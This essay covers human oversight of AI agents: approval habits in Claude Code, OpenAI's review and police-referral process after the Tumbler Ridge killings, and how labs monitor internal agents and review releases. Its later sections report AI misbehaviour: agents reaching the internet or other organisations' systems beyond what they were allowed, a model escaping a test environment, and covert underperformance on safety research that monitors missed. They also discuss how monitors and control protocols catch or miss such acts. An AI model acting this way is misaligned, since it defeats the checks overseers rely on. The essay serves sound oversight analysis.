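Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports from an earlier Anthropic study that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, a share that rises to more than 40% by the time they have used it 750 times. The increase could reflect growing complacency, but Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to be moving from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed. Neither figure measures how many dangerous actions they notice.

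Mitchell and colleagues also answer several objections. To the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, they reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these help, but point out that explanations can be wrong and can make people trust a system too much. To the suggestion that better-behaved models will make oversight unnecessary, they answer that nobody has demonstrated such models and that the law requires oversight now.

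Mitchell and colleagues suggest having users record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation, take regular breaks, rotate between tasks, and practise without AI. They also favour testing reviewers with planted errors and giving those who miss them a break or more training. They warn that this testing is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the results. Few of these measures would appeal to a company that adopted an agent to save time, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

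### Reviewing plans and setting boundaries

The main reply to their argument is that approving single commands was never the best use of a person's judgement. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes a plan, which the user can edit, reject or approve before the agent changes any code. Anthropic argues that this moves oversight from individual steps to the overall strategy, where users most want a say. xAI's coding agent also keeps the plan review, even when the user has turned on automatic approval of single steps.

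Like Anthropic, Mitchell and colleagues want companies to limit what agents may do without approval, save people's attention for decisions that need it, and let people review related actions together. The two differ more on what software can take over. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks for properties that don't require judgement, whereas Anthropic's classifier has to judge whether the user consented, which is where it most often fails.

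Plan review also can't cover what the agent decides after the user approves the plan. In one incident inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt. A plan to "upload the report" would have looked harmless to a careful reviewer, because the agent turned to the public site only after the upload failed. Approving a plan can even reduce later scrutiny, since the first option Claude Code offers is to accept the plan and continue in auto mode.

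Boundaries work better here because they apply to steps that nobody foresaw. A user can tell Claude not to send any code to the shared repository, and the classifier will block attempts to do so. But that instruction exists only in the conversation, and can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. Deny rules in the settings are firmer. Anthropic advises organisations to use them for actions that must never run, because they block an action before it reaches the classifier and administrators can stop users from overriding them. At Nuro, engineers use deny rules for the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete a folder and everything in it.

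Willison would go further and run agents without access to data or tools that could cause serious harm. This takes work to do well, because an agent that can't reach the database can't repair it. A company could give the agent a copy of the database with invented customers, then have an engineer apply the finished repair to the real one. She would review one change whose importance she understands. Auto mode may give her more of these changes to review, though, since Anthropic reports that its business customers who use it submit about 25% more code changes.

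## How ChatGPT conversations reach human reviewers and the police

OpenAI lets ChatGPT's answers go out without human approval, but its software flags some accounts and conversations, and its staff read those afterwards. People who confide in a chatbot may not expect anyone at the company to read what they write, whereas developers who run a coding agent usually know that something is checking its commands. Like the reviewers in most of the earlier cases, OpenAI's reviewers have to judge whether the software has made a mistake, but they also have to judge whether the user is going to hurt somebody.

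In June 2025, OpenAI reviewed one such account and banned its user but didn't tell the police. In February 2026, she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in northern British Columbia. Survivors, victims' families and the province are now suing OpenAI.

### From an automated flag to a referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a post from April, describes the process in stages:

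| Stage | Who acts | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Automated systems | Whether an account or conversation needs a person's attention |
| Review in context | Trained staff | Whether to dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case |
| Deeper investigation | Staff, with outside experts in difficult cases | How serious the risk is, judged against structured criteria |
| Outside contact | OpenAI | Whether to notify the police or, in some cases, a parent |

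The automated systems include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known harmful material. These systems detect signals but do not reliably identify intent. A novelist describing a massacre and a person planning one may type nearly the same sentence, so reviewers also read the surrounding conversation and look for patterns in the user's behaviour over time.

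Most cases that lead to action end with a ban or another measure that involves only OpenAI and the user. A ban can extend to the user's other accounts, and the user can appeal. OpenAI can ban a user without a deeper investigation, which it conducts only when a case shows signs of serious real-world harm. It notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

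Parents can link their account to their teenager's. If the software and the reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI may alert the parents without showing them the conversation. In April, OpenAI was also preparing a feature to let adults name a trusted contact.

Each stage handles fewer cases with more care, so the effort spent on each case rises with the possible harm. But no reviewer reads a dangerous conversation if the software fails to flag it.

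### The account OpenAI banned in June 2025

In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February 2026, OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained how the company had handled the attacker's account (O'Leary, 2026). The automated system detected the account, and staff then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to refer her to the police. They closed the account in June 2025 but didn't refer her because they had not found "credible and imminent planning".

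On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old user killed two family members at home, six people at a school, and then herself, Weichel reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026). The attack also injured 27 people, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

The attacker had got around the ban by opening a second account. OpenAI already had a system for spotting banned users who return, but found this account only after her name became public, and then passed it to the police. O'Leary promised better detection of repeat offenders and periodic checks of the automated systems' thresholds.

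A ban stops a user from getting help through one account, but it also stops the company from monitoring her there. If she returns under a new account that nobody links to the old one, the next reviewer won't have the history that made the first account worrying. Leaving a dangerous user's access open to watch her would be hard to defend, but a ban without a referral can leave nobody watching her, so it becomes more important to recognise returning users.

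### Three thresholds

The case is easier to analyse if the decisions to flag, ban and refer are kept apart:

| Threshold | What has to be true | The account in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | Software detects signs of a violation or of harmful activity | Crossed |
| Ban | Reviewers find that the user broke OpenAI's rules | Crossed |
| Referral | OpenAI finds a sufficiently imminent and credible danger to others | Not crossed, according to OpenAI |

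A wrong flag wastes a few minutes of staff time and intrudes on the user's privacy. A wrong ban takes away a service, but OpenAI can restore it on appeal. A wrong referral may send police to the home of someone who has done nothing, and OpenAI can't reverse that. A company therefore has good reason to require more evidence at each step.

But a missed referral can also do the most harm. In the refund example, one could argue for paying small claims automatically because a mistake in the customer's favour cost only $40. With police referrals, however, a mistake in either direction can be serious.

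OpenAI and the people suing it agree that the software flagged the account and that staff banned the user. Their dispute about the review is over the third threshold. Because the software had already flagged this account, a more sensitive detector would not have changed the decision in June 2025, though it might have found the second account.

### Who decided, and by what standard

British Columbia alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended referring the account to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leadership refused (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). Nobody has proved this in court. O'Leary's letter gives OpenAI's conclusion without mentioning any disagreement among staff.

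Both accounts could be true, since reviewers might have recommended a referral and managers might then have decided that the case fell short of the threshold. The conversations show what the reviewers could have read, but not who recommended what, who overruled them or why. A good log of the review would include that information, if OpenAI kept one. For a decision this serious, the log should include the reviewer's recommendation even when somebody more senior rejects it.

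Escalating a case to a senior manager is supposed to bring in more expertise, such as knowledge of the law and of how earlier referrals turned out. But the manager may also worry about the company's reputation for privacy, and may read only a summary of an exchange that the reviewer read in full. If nobody records why the manager overruled the reviewer, an outsider can't tell whether the change was sound.

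OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for referring accounts to the police. O'Leary wrote that mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts had helped to refine the criteria, which can now cover users who never discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered it today.

Part of the change is in the wording. In June 2025 the reviewers looked for imminent *planning*, and OpenAI now looks for imminent *risk*, which can exist without a stated plan. The test still includes the word "imminent", although the attack came about eight months after the ban. If the new criteria would have covered this user, OpenAI must be reading "imminent" broadly or relying on signs of danger it has not made public.

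O'Leary's statement suggests that the old criteria were too narrow, at least for this case, but it is not an admission that staff misapplied them. It also doesn't show how many harmless users the new criteria would send to the police. OpenAI could estimate that number by applying the new criteria to a large set of old cases.

The work with experts began several months before the letter, so at least some of it probably came before the attack. O'Leary doesn't mention whether staff went back over recently banned accounts as the criteria changed. A company that keeps records of its near misses can recheck them whenever it lowers a threshold. If it doesn't, the new standard protects people only from users whom the software flags later.

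### Twelve thousand wrong flags a week

OpenAI said in September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users. If its software wrongly flagged one harmless user in 100,000 as a possible attacker each week, a very low false positive rate, it would still flag 12,000 harmless people a week. This rate and the others in this example are invented.

Now suppose that 20 users a week reveal a genuine plan for an attack, and that the software flags 16 of them. Reviewers would receive 12,016 cases, of which one in 751 would be real. A reviewer who dismissed every case without reading it would be right 99.9% of the time.

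Keeping reviewers attentive is harder than finding the staff time. At five minutes a case, the reviews would take about 1,000 hours a week, or 25 full-time employees. But a reviewer who reads 100 cases a day would see a real plan about once every seven or eight working days, and people get worse at spotting things that rarely appear. OpenAI could use seeded tests to check whether reviewers still notice threats, by mixing in conversations that experts have written to resemble real ones.

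Small differences in the reviewers' accuracy would have large effects on who hears from the police:

| Harmless flagged users whom reviewers wrongly refer | Wrong referrals a week | Correct referrals a week | Share of referrals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 120 | 12 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 12 | 12 | 50% |

Both rows assume that the reviewers correctly refer 12 of the 16 real cases. A false positive rate of 1% is lower than that of most medical tests, but ten out of eleven referrals would still concern somebody with no plan to attack anyone. For half of the referrals to be correct, the reviewers would have to clear 999 out of every 1,000 harmless people they review.

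OpenAI also can't rely on random sampling to discover what its software misses. With 20 real cases among 1.2 billion users, a random sample of a million people would contain one only about once in every 60 attempts. Staff would read the chats of a great many innocent people and learn almost nothing. It would be more useful for OpenAI to check, after each known attack or arrest, whether the person had an account, and to find the stage at which it dropped out of the process. That method only covers people whom the police identify, but it is how OpenAI found the second account.

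### What 200 referrals can tell us

OpenAI wrote in a 30 October post that it had "made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), an article on an AI news site. That is about 15 referrals a week, or one during the quarter for every six million weekly users.

At the hypothetical rate above, the software would produce 156,000 wrong flags in a quarter. Even if OpenAI made 200 referrals and all were mistakes, it would have referred only about one in 780 of those wrong flags. So the total is good evidence that the company refers sparingly, if its software flags people at a similar rate. It isn't evidence that the company refers the right people, because the total would be the same whether the referrals were correct or not.

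OpenAI gave no baseline for the figure, as Rijo pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). The looser criteria may have had a large effect if there were 50 referrals in the third quarter of 2025, but they have changed very little if there were 190. Bot Mutiny adds that OpenAI didn't break the total down by place or outcome. OpenAI linked to two news items as examples of referrals that had made a difference, but it picked the examples itself and would naturally choose successes.

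OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page says the company sent 126,597 reports about child exploitation to a US clearing house, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, in the first half of 2026. In the same period, it received 146 government requests for the content of users' data, 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests. The page doesn't say how many referrals OpenAI makes to the police on its own initiative. If the third quarter was typical, there are more than twice as many of these referrals as content requests.

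OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in 2027, as Constantin reported in *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026). It will cover the second half of 2026 and should provide more figures. To judge the thresholds, readers would need the number of accounts at each stage and some measure of what happened next, such as how often the police found a weapon or decided that there was no threat. Even those outcomes are hard to interpret, because when the police visit someone and no attack follows, the visit may have prevented one or there may never have been a plan.

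### The privacy objection

Most people whose conversations reach a human reviewer under a system like this will have done nothing dangerous. They may have written about anger at a parent, a violent film or a frightening thought they would never act on. A stranger still reads their conversations, though OpenAI reduces the chance of a leak by limiting reviewers' access to user information and binding them to confidentiality.

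Police who request someone's messages usually have to justify the request, often to a judge, but when a company refers a user to the police without being asked, its own staff decide whether the evidence is good enough. OpenAI describes an appeal for users it bans but none for users it refers, who may not learn of the referral until an officer arrives. That visit can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

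Monitoring may also drive away the people it is meant to find. Someone troubled by violent thoughts might stop telling ChatGPT about them, and so miss its referrals to crisis lines and encouragement to seek help. Someone with a real plan can use an open-weight model on their own computer, where no company keeps a log. How often this happens is unknown, but in both cases reviewers would find a smaller share of these people, while ordinary users would still lose privacy.

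Chats can also become public later, for as long as the company keeps them, which depends partly on the log-retention law discussed with the EU AI Act. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that a judge in California ordered the release of the attacker's conversations in early December 2026. The News International reports that the judge rejected OpenAI's argument that federal communications privacy law applied to the accounts, and ordered the removal of most redactions. The case shows that a company's promise of confidentiality has limits, though a case about a mass killing is a poor guide to how courts would treat an ordinary user's chats.

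### The case for earlier referral

The argument for calling the police sooner starts from the difference in harm. Let r be the chance that a flagged user will carry out an attack, s the chance that a referral would prevent it, A the harm of an attack and H the harm that a mistaken referral does to an innocent person. Ignoring staff time, a referral is worthwhile when

r × s × A > (1 − r) × H.

Suppose an attack does 10,000 times as much harm as a mistaken referral, and a referral has a 30% chance of preventing the attack. Calling the police then does more good than harm on average whenever the chance of an attack is above about one in 3,000. Most people would need a far higher chance than that before calling a threat credible, let alone imminent.

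In the example with 12,016 flags a week, each flagged user has a one in 751 chance of being a real case. If every real plan would lead to an attack, OpenAI would refer all 12,016 to the police under the rule. But the calculation assumes a 30% chance of prevention, and police forces that received thousands of weak tips a week from one company would soon stop investigating them properly. The police are in effect another set of reviewers, and like a refund clerk, they catch a smaller share of real cases when overloaded. If the chance of prevention fell to 3%, the threshold for referral would rise to about one in 300, and referring everyone would do more harm than good.

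A better argument for earlier referral is that the police have information OpenAI lacks. They may know about a previous call to the house or an attempt to buy a gun. If they found something 50 times as common among real attackers as among people the software wrongly flagged, the odds that the person was a real attacker would rise from 1:750 to 1:15, and most people would want somebody to follow that up. OpenAI would never learn this if it waited to refer people until its own evidence was strong enough. But the police would have to look into many innocent people to find the few with such a warning sign, so the gain depends on whether they can do the first check quickly and without a visit.

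A company also has options besides banning a user and calling the police. In June 2025 OpenAI had not yet introduced parental controls. Since July 2026 it has alerted parents when it deactivates a linked teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence, according to Bot Mutiny. In October it announced that ChatGPT could in future end a chat automatically if the user seemed fixated on violence, and that it might temporarily pause an account after several such chats.

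These steps suit weaker evidence, because wrongly ending a chat does only small, reversible harm. But a parental alert reaches nobody unless the accounts are linked, and an attacker can get around a pause by using another service. OpenAI has not published evidence of how well these steps work.

### The lawsuits and the duty to act

Victims and their families have filed dozens of lawsuits in the US District Court in San Francisco, alleging that OpenAI was negligent in not reporting the user. Witnesses to the attack announced 30 more around the start of September 2026. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation, according to the Winnipeg Free Press's *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

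Later that month OpenAI asked the court to dismiss dozens of the claims and leave the matter to British Columbia's courts. It argued that the case involves the province's policing, mental health treatment, firearms regulation and schools, and that the witnesses and records are there. The province filed its own suit in San Francisco anyway. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, reasoned that OpenAI was in the United States when it decided not to report. She also complained that the company had refused to share the chat history, which the December order now requires it to disclose. That order does not decide whether OpenAI was negligent.

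The suits also criticise ChatGPT's replies to the user. The News International reports that the judge saw ChatGPT's interactions with someone who had said she was a minor as a central issue. OpenAI could therefore lose over those replies even if it wins on the referral.

The legal difficulty with the referral is that common law doesn't usually require people to protect a stranger from somebody else, though American courts recognise exceptions. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's supreme court held that a psychotherapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Some users confide in ChatGPT as they would in a therapist, but they are not OpenAI's patients. Users also may never name a target, which is partly why the old criteria failed.

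Another exception covers people who volunteer to protect others and do it carelessly. British Columbia comes close to this idea when it alleges that OpenAI "stayed silent and assumed the risk" of what followed. Under the usual American rule, though, the carelessness generally must have increased the danger, or someone must have relied on the protection. OpenAI could answer that the ban left the public no worse off than if the company had never looked. The province might reply that people relied on OpenAI's assurances that ChatGPT was safe, but it would have to show that someone would have acted differently without them.

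OpenAI has already contested the duty in Florida, where a woman is suing it over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company argues that it could not have known the attacker's plans and had no legal obligation to alert anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The first argument looks harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, because OpenAI's staff had reviewed and banned the user months before. But they could have known that she had broken the rules on violent content without knowing that she would kill.

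British Columbia's filing also states that "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." In June 2025, however, OpenAI didn't know which user would go on to kill, so the precaution it could actually have taken was a rule to call the police about every user who looked equally dangerous. Under the Learned Hand formula, the burden of one call is trivial compared with eight deaths, but the burden of that rule depends on how many such users there were. The province has a strong argument if there were ten and a much weaker one if there were 10,000. OpenAI's records of its reviews are probably a better source for that number than the conversations.

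A ruling for either side would affect how companies monitor their users. If reviewing a conversation creates a legal duty, the easiest way for a company to avoid liability is to review fewer conversations or keep fewer records. US law on child sexual abuse material has a similar weakness, since it requires online companies to report material they know about but not to search for it. Lawmakers could reduce this incentive by requiring some monitoring for threats to life and protecting companies that make a reasonable decision and record their reasons.

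Companies could also refer too many people to the police. The family of someone killed can sue over a missing referral, but a user who gets a needless police visit is unlikely to win much in court and may never find out why the officers came. A company that pays damages only when it fails to make a referral will tend to pass doubtful cases to the police, and innocent users will suffer the consequences.

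## How AI labs monitor their own agents and review releases

AI companies also use agents in their own work, and their staff often get the strongest models first. In July 2026, Anthropic had not released its most capable model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, treats that model as one of the two that matter most. Agents like these write the company's code and run its experiments. Their mistakes can do more harm than a coding assistant that deletes one customer's files, because a spoiled safety experiment or training program could affect every later model.

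That July, a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release got out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI called this a "warning shot", according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* listed the incident as one of two signs of growing risk. The other was early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks by itself.

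### What the monitors record and who sees the alerts

The basic arrangement resembles OpenAI's review of ChatGPT conversations. The company stores a transcript of each agent's work, another AI model searches it for signs of trouble, and people examine what that model flags. Much of this happens after the agent has acted, so people are "on the loop", supervising the agent rather than approving each action. Anthropic also uses measures that stop an action before it happens, including isolated environments, blocking classifiers and code reviews.

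OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers followed by a human response. The first layer is a set of activation probes, small detectors that read a model's internal computations. The next three are a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. The order makes sense because probes use little enough compute to run on everything, while investigations use too much.

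Anthropic's search of its old logs gives an idea of the numbers. In July, it disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. After finding a fourth incident, Anthropic searched far more widely, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains:

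| Step | Transcripts or incidents |
|---|---|
| Transcripts scanned for signs of internet access | About 481 million |
| Transcripts flagged and then reviewed by Claude | 9.2 million |
| Incidents of this severity or worse | 4, all already known |

One person spending five minutes on each flagged transcript would have needed about 380 years of full-time work to complete the second step. Random sampling wouldn't have helped, because incidents this rare would almost never turn up in a sample.

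The search found all four known incidents, which served as an accidental seeded test. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because Anthropic knew about the incidents when it designed the search, and a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16.

One serious incident can matter more than thousands of trivial alerts, so Anthropic compared what its search found with the incidents it already knew about. After these incidents, Anthropic extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and kept some closed until staff could review them by hand.

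OpenAI now monitors everything its frontier models produce in research and in staff use. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* puts the compute overhead of the August expansion of this monitoring at 20%. That is a lot for ordinary office tasks, but the rule from the refund example can justify it when the possible loss is large enough and the monitors catch a reasonable share of the problems. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its monitors had mostly missed a model's covert underperformance on some safety research.

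### The September pause and the 35-second halt

On 20 September 2026, an agent in training at OpenAI gained limited access to the internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job about two and a half hours after that. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated the cause, and added blocks in two independent layers.

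Nearly nine-tenths of the delay came after a person had started to look, so a quicker decision could have saved hours, while a faster detector would have saved a few minutes at most.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes what the company has changed since the summer. Frontier training now runs without an internet connection, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep testing whether the isolation holds. A central system called the Control Room can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. It acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop button. If the Control Room fails, model output to frontier research jobs stops too.

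The 35 seconds start when somebody gives the order, so they don't include the time it takes to decide. For one kind of alert, OpenAI has removed that decision. If the monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, the system stops the job automatically and calls the security staff. This seems sensible because researchers can restart a job that was stopped by mistake, losing some computing time, whereas a model on the internet may do something that nobody can undo.

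### From research to staff use to release

OpenAI divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before each move to the next:

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment without internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | The internet, the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure | The model's own training to behave as intended, classifiers and monitoring |
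| Release | Customers and their systems | The same training, classifiers and investigations after the fact |

OpenAI demands more evidence as more people and systems are exposed to a model. Before a model can leave isolation, OpenAI tests whether it respects security restrictions and how easy it is to monitor. In one kind of test, OpenAI replays records of staff coding sessions to see how the model behaves. Before release, OpenAI runs more safety evaluations and automated attacks, and publishes the results. Outside organisations also test the most capable models.

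Containment changes in the opposite direction and is strictest in research, when the fewest people use the model. OpenAI gives several reasons. A model in research hasn't finished its safety training. Researchers also sometimes run it on a scale that customers don't, as when OpenAI used 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. And training involves huge numbers of actions that nobody checks one by one.

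OpenAI considers the move to staff use a major change in risk, even though it has far fewer employees than ChatGPT has users. An agent with access to the company's source code can affect the systems OpenAI uses to build and run its models, so the number of users is a poor measure of the risk. Employees who use OpenAI's coding agent must by default use a tool that checks risky-looking actions and can send them back to the user, much like the check Anthropic offers its customers.

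OpenAI also reviews alerts from staff use before a release. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how, earlier that year, a small group of employees was trying out a model designed to work alone for long periods when monitoring revealed unwanted behaviour that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on what had happened and built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the model should continue. OpenAI then restored limited access.

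When OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior than the old ones, and everything they missed was of low severity. But there were few of these situations, and they came from the kind of incident that had prompted the redesign. New problems are harder to catch, which is a good reason to limit access at first.

The required safeguards also depend on what a model can do. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI can't release a model that reaches the "High" level in a dangerous area until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, it also needs such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September that Astra was the first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws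 in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision. As in Canada, the organisation that wants to use the system also judges how dangerous it is. The board committee provides some protection if it learns which recommendations the leaders rejected. That requires a record of who recommended what, which is also the main issue in the dispute over the Tumbler Ridge account.

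### Written safety cases

During the September pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial, error and reward). Ideally, these would be safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about how much risk a system poses. The aviation and nuclear industries already use safety cases.

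For example, a developer might claim that a model in training can't reach the internet. The safety case would describe the barriers, the attempts to break them, the monitoring records and the findings of any investigation into earlier failures. A reviewer could then challenge a specific piece of evidence instead of arguing over a general impression of safety. OpenAI says it may stop training or hold back a release if the evidence falls short of its standard.

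OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that nobody has seen before. An engineer who tests a wing until it breaks can expect the next one to break at about the same load, but one model's test results are a less reliable guide to how the next model will behave.

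### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's Risk Report makes a similar argument. It concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend, was low as of July 2026. Its central claim is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be good at undermining oversight without leaving evidence. If so, it is reassuring that monitoring has found nothing catastrophic.

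Part of the case relies on Anthropic's expectation that a model inclined to cause harm would probably try more than once, and that monitoring would catch at least one attempt in time. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of being caught, monitoring will catch at least one of ten about 97% of the time. If the attempts are all alike, the figure could be much closer to 30%. Repetition also can't help when the first successful attempt does permanent damage, and Anthropic makes a separate argument about irreversible threats.

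METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

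If the risk is low because monitoring works, it could stay low as models improve, but if it is low because models aren't capable enough, it will rise with the next few releases. In August, Anthropic argued that it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web. METR's review supports the conclusion that those models posed little catastrophic risk at the time, but it gives much less support for crediting the safeguards.

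METR's review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it removed nothing. Its feedback led to minor changes in wording and method but did not change METR's conclusions.

### What an outside reviewer can check

In a public report, a company chooses which evidence to publish and writes its own summary of it. An outside reviewer with access to the original data can check that summary. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on whether AI could automate research, it found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR also considered the survey too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk. It still agreed that the risk was very low, largely because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

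According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic also showed METR unpublished material for that review, including an internal review and results from its internal monitoring. Preparing to share material with an outsider can also uncover problems. Anthropic found its fourth cybersecurity incident when staff gathering transcripts for METR came across a set that the first search had not covered.

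A reviewer who works with several companies can also compare them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a pilot assessment of the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

More access can also change a reviewer's conclusions. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the August report and extensive unpublished data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. This time Anthropic could remove only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had removed any and whether the findings depended on it.

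AI labs are starting to give outside assessors closer access. In October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team, and it cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, as 春夏冬 reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a similar scheme with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Its rules cover conversations with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Employees can tell assessors things that logs don't record, such as whether anyone acts on the alerts.

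Outsiders on site could also test the monitoring by planting transcripts without warning the staff who handle alerts. These tests would measure the catch rate, how quickly a planted transcript reaches a person, and whether that person rates its severity correctly. If the catch rates were published, readers could judge a lab's monitoring without seeing its confidential transcripts.
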